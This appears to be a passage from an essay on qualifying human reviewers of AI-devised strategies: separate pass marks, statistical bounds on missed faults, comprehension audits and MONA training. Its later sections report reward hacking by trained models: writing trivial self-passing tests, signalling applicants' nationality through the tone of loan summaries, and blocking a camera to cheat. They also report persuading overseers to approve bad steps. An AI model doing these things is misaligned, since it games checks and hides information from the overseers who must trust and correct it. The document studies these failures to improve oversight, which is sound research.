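Reviewer C did well on everything and is the only one of the three who might approve plans alone. Whether C should do so depends on how much harm the missed faults would cause.

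### Separate pass marks

Each ability needs its own pass mark. If each test counts equally and the third is scored by the share of correct decisions, A averages 84%, B 73% and C 87%, so A would pass if the only requirement were an average of 80%. A's good predictions make up for missed faults in the average, but at work they wouldn't stop a faulty plan that A had already approved.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people need a minimum level of understanding for their oversight to mean anything. They say reviewers must remain able to check a result, reconstruct the reasoning behind it and recognise the limits within which it holds. They expect oversight to collapse abruptly below that minimum rather than decline gradually. Theirs is a position paper, so the abrupt collapse is a hypothesis, but if they are right, strength in one of these abilities can't make up for a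 lack of another.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes making such a minimum a condition for continuing work. Independent auditors would question staff at AI companies about research that AI systems helped to produce. The staff would have to answer without AI help, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They could share the knowledge between them, but each important aspect would need at least one person who could answer questions about it. Auditors would grade their understanding topic by topic, and a single critical gap would fail them. The company would then have to pause any release that depends on the work until the staff had closed the gap.

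Bodkin and colleagues have not yet piloted these audits and describe their grading rules as immature. They want the audits because people may be approving more work with less attention. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line in the open-source AI projects they studied had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted code and 46% for code with no detected AI use. Fewer comments suggest less attention but don't show how much reviewers understood.

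A drawback of separate pass marks is that they make capable people more likely to fail by bad luck. Suppose a reviewer can answer 85% of all possible questions in each of three areas, and the pass mark is 16 out of 20 in each. The reviewer has an 83% chance of passing any one test but only a 57% chance of passing all three. With a single pass mark of 48 out of 60 across all three areas, the chance would be about 90%. Longer tests reduce the problem. With 60 questions per area and the same 80% pass mark, the chance of passing all three is about 71%.

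The pass mark for finding faults should depend on how much harm a missed fault would do. If 50 of 1,000 plans are faulty, a reviewer who misses 10% of faults will approve five faulty plans, and whoever appoints the reviewer has to decide whether that is tolerable. The test should also limit how many sound plans a reviewer may reject. Both thresholds should be set before anyone sees the scores, because it is tempting to choose a pass mark that a respected colleague has just reached.

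### What a perfect score rules out

A reviewer who catches all 20 planted faults may still miss some in future. If the reviewer's true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 faults, this gives a limit of about 14%. A reviewer who missed more than 14% of such faults would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. The limit is one-sided because the only concern here is that the true miss rate might be higher than the score suggests. The table gives the limits for longer and shorter tests, and for reviewers who miss one or two faults.

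| Planted faults | None missed | One missed | Two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 6% |

C caught 18 of 20, so C's miss rate could be as high as 28%. B got nine out of ten on heaps but could still miss up to 39% of faulty heap plans, so the score is weak evidence for letting B approve heap plans. Even a reviewer who caught all 20 faults could let through about seven of the 50 faulty plans in the example.

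Adding reviewers to a panel helps less than it seems to, because people who learned from the same explanation may share its blind spots. If three reviewers each miss 14% of faults independently, all three will miss the same fault only about 0.3% of the time, but in the worst case they all miss the same 14%. The examiner should therefore record which faults each person misses, not just how many. Similarly, if three people each score perfectly on the same 20 plans, their 60 correct answers still cover only 20 faults.

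Another problem is that the best score among many candidates may be due to luck. If 30 people each have a 14% chance of missing any given fault, there is a nearly 80% chance that at least one of them will get a perfect score. An employer should test that person again on new plans before relying on the score.

Bodkin and colleagues use the same arithmetic to decide how many audits a company needs. If a quarter of its projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have about a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. They state that these figures assume random selection and independent failures.

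### When real faults differ from planted ones

These limits apply only to faults like the planted ones. If 80% of the faults in real plans resemble those in the test and the reviewer never notices the other 20%, a reviewer with a perfect score could still miss up to 0.8 × 14% + 20%, or about 31%, of real faults. If only half the real faults resemble the planted ones, the figure is 57%. Adding more faults of the planted kinds to the test could not bring these figures below 20% and 50%.

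Nobody can calculate the true figure in advance, because it depends on faults nobody has thought of yet, such as the ring attack on KataGo before it was discovered. Covering more kinds of fault helps, but it leaves fewer questions for each kind. If a test has 20 faults split evenly among four kinds, a reviewer who catches them all has caught only five of each, and could still miss up to 45% of any one kind.

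Once people are using the strategy, they can compare the faults that occur with those in the test. Whenever a reviewer has missed a fault, the examiner should write new questions about that kind of fault and test the reviewers again. This works only if someone eventually discovers the missed faults, for instance by checking a random sample of approved plans much more thoroughly.

### Testing the people who will approve

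An experiment on volunteers can show that an explanation helps, but it doesn't qualify anyone else to approve the strategy. In the invented Nim experiment, people who read the AI's explanation averaged 9 out of 12, with a standard deviation of 3, so close to half of them could fail if the pass mark were 9. A group average is a reason to choose one explanation over another, but appointing a reviewer requires that person's own scores. The four grandmasters' rise from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51 is evidence about the lessons, but it would not qualify any of them to approve AlphaZero's plans.

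A few successes also don't show how a whole profession would do. If five doctors all pass a test on a treatment strategy, the formula used for planted faults shows that up to 45% of similar doctors might still fail it. Doctors who volunteer for such a study may also be more interested than those who later have to approve the treatments.

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the company would decide who attends, but the auditors would check its list against the project's records. The auditors could call in others who had a real part in the work and disregard attendees who had none. When an expert leaves, those who continue the work would have to show within a set time that they understand it. The suggested limit for important systems is two months.

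### Keeping the questions fresh and hidden

A test also loses its value if developers use it repeatedly to choose explanations. Suppose an AI system writes 20 explanations of Nim, and a team tries each on 30 new people with the same 12 questions. Even if all 20 explanations are equally good, the highest group average will be about one question above the true average by luck. Testing the explanation that scored highest on another group of people removes this error.

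Testing new people with the same questions doesn't remove a second problem, which is that selection favours explanations that teach the test. If every question has three different heaps of up to seven objects, a learner needs to know only seven balanced positions:

- 1, 2, 3
- 1, 4, 5
- 1, 6, 7
- 2, 4, 6
- 2, 5, 7
- 3, 4, 7
- 3, 5, 6

Every unbalanced position in the test has a winning move that leads to one of these positions. An explanation that just lists them could score higher than a good account of the powers of two, although it wouldn't help the learner with heaps of 9, 10 and 12. The team might never notice, because the scores would keep rising. This can happen even if the system that writes the explanations never sees the questions, as long as the team keeps the explanations that score best on them.

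It is safest to use one set of questions while improving the explanations and keep another for a single final test. The final questions should include kinds of cases that the first set lacks. The system that writes the explanations should not have access to the final questions or people's answers to them. If the team revises the explanations after seeing the final scores, it needs a new final test.

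Examiners can also write questions on the spot. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI-based examination in which students answer questions about code they have submitted. They may use AI to write the code and to prepare, but the questions are about particular lines and are written during the examination. Students may have to say why they made a design choice or what the code would do if an input changed, which a prepared explanation is unlikely to cover. One student whose code looked machine-generated scored 92, while another who could not explain a line of their own script scored 69. *greCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a supervised test in which researchers answer questions that a program generates from their own manuscript. Institutions could use the results to judge whether to credit the researchers with the expertise the manuscript displays.

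Nobody has checked how hard improvised questions are. An examiner who wants to compare reviewers should therefore ask everyone some of the same questions, and use improvised ones to find out whether good answers were rehearsed.

### When nobody passes

If no reviewer reaches the pass mark, the explanation may be poor or the lesson too short, so it is worth trying a different explanation, more practice and reviewers with more background knowledge. But each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so anyone who then passes should take a further test. If well-taught experts still fail, the strategy may be too complex for anyone to understand well enough in the time available.

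One option is to reject a strategy that reviewers don't understand. Suppose a strategy would gain 1 million dollars if it works and lose 10 million if it fails. Approving it is worthwhile on average only if its chance of working is above about 91%, and reviewers who don't understand it can't easily tell whether that chance is 80% or 99%. The case for rejection is strongest when a failure would be large and irreversible. But rejection also means giving up good strategies along with bad ones, and in medicine, for instance, patients also die when they go without a better treatment.

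Another option is to use the strategy only in cases that people can check. In Nim, beginners who can't follow the powers of two could let the program play from two unequal heaps, because they can see whether its move leaves two equal ones. A hospital could follow an AI's dosing plan only where each dose falls within the range its doctors already use. This keeps some of the benefit, and people learn more about the strategy as they use it. However, a sequence of steps can do harm even if each step is within its limits. Safe limits are also hard to set because, as Google DeepMind researchers note in a paper on training AI systems, there are usually many ways to reach any outcome in the real world.

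The last option is to rely on other evidence, such as a proof, a controlled trial or a long record of use. A computer-checked proof can settle whether a strategy meets a precisely stated goal, even if nobody can follow the proof. A trial can show that a treatment works before anyone knows why. By the formula above, 299 successes without a failure put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, if future cases resemble past ones. A good record is weaker evidence where others can adapt, as when a new kind of opponent beat KataGo after its years of wins. It is also weak where failures are rare or take a long time to show.

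Bodkin and colleagues accept some opacity too. They want staff to understand the design of their work and how it behaves, but don't expect them to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the industry knows. They accept review by another AI as a substitute for human understanding only if someone has shown that such review is adequate.

It is often best to start by restricting the strategy to a limited set of cases, if people can reliably tell which cases qualify. Other evidence can then justify adding more cases in stages, as long as failures show up quickly and people can undo the damage.

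### Rewarding only steps that people approve in advance

The same choice arises earlier, when developers decide which strategies an AI should learn at all. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a system for how things turn out, so it can learn a series of steps whose purpose nobody sees. Some of these series exploit a flaw in the way the developers measure success, which is known as reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a form of training meant to keep the system to plans that its overseers can understand. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

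r = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the step will help later. What happens afterwards does not change the reward for the step, so the system gains nothing from preparing a trick that pays off later.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests that almost any program would pass. When trained with MONA, it didn't learn to do this. It scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on independent ones.

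Farquhar and colleagues want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of a model made from the summaries, the first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summaries. Delegating approval to a better predictor carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the step without understanding why it worked. Good results are therefore a riskier basis for approval when the system is being trained on that approval than when someone is judging a finished strategy.

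The proposal includes stricter and looser ways to approve a step. In the strictest, overseers ask whether the step would help them finish the job themselves, so reviewers must be able to use the strategy in new cases. In a looser version, they predict how useful the step will be if the AI carries on, which depends more on foreseeing consequences and finding faults than on using the strategy. Farquhar and colleagues expect the looser version to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making and carrying one out.

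Filan (2025) raised a difficulty with this in an interview with David Lindner, one of the developers of MONA. An overseer who doesn't foresee that a step will pay off has no special reason to approve it, and one who sees that it will pay off by bad means will refuse. The danger is an overseer who foresees the payoff but not the bad means, for example one who sees that a company structure will raise profits but not that it will do so through shady dealings. Reviewer A, who predicts well but misses faults, resembles this overseer. Lindner thought such cases less likely than the other two, but agreed that a prediction market could produce them.

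MONA also leaves the system with an incentive to win approval for a bad step by making it look good. The developers would allow the system to explain a step before the overseer decides, but they warn that this can make such persuasion more likely. Overseers therefore still need testing under MONA, including on how many wrong proposals they accept after reading an explanation.

Refusing steps that nobody understands can mean losing good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They think a system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They did not recommend accepting this loss for the AI systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited, but they expected the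 trade-off to change as systems became more capable and people less able to judge the results.

The loss may be smaller than the example suggests. Filan pointed out that commentators did not dismiss the move once they had seen it, and that looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to make sense of a program's strange openings. Lindner added that he often recognises a good research proposal that he would not have come up with. A mathematical result also supports MONA. If approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after taking over from that point, a perfectly trained system will do at least as well as the expert.

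Real approval is less accurate than that. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from simple learned models in a toy world where a system can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with ideal approval produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, the system never cheated but produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about the effects of imperfect approval, because training lasted 1,536 steps instead of about a million, and a system that mostly fails has few chances to cheat.

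Filan suggested an experiment in Go that would measure the tradeoff more directly. Researchers would train a program on the approval of a second program that plays like a strong amateur, then see how far the first program surpasses the second.
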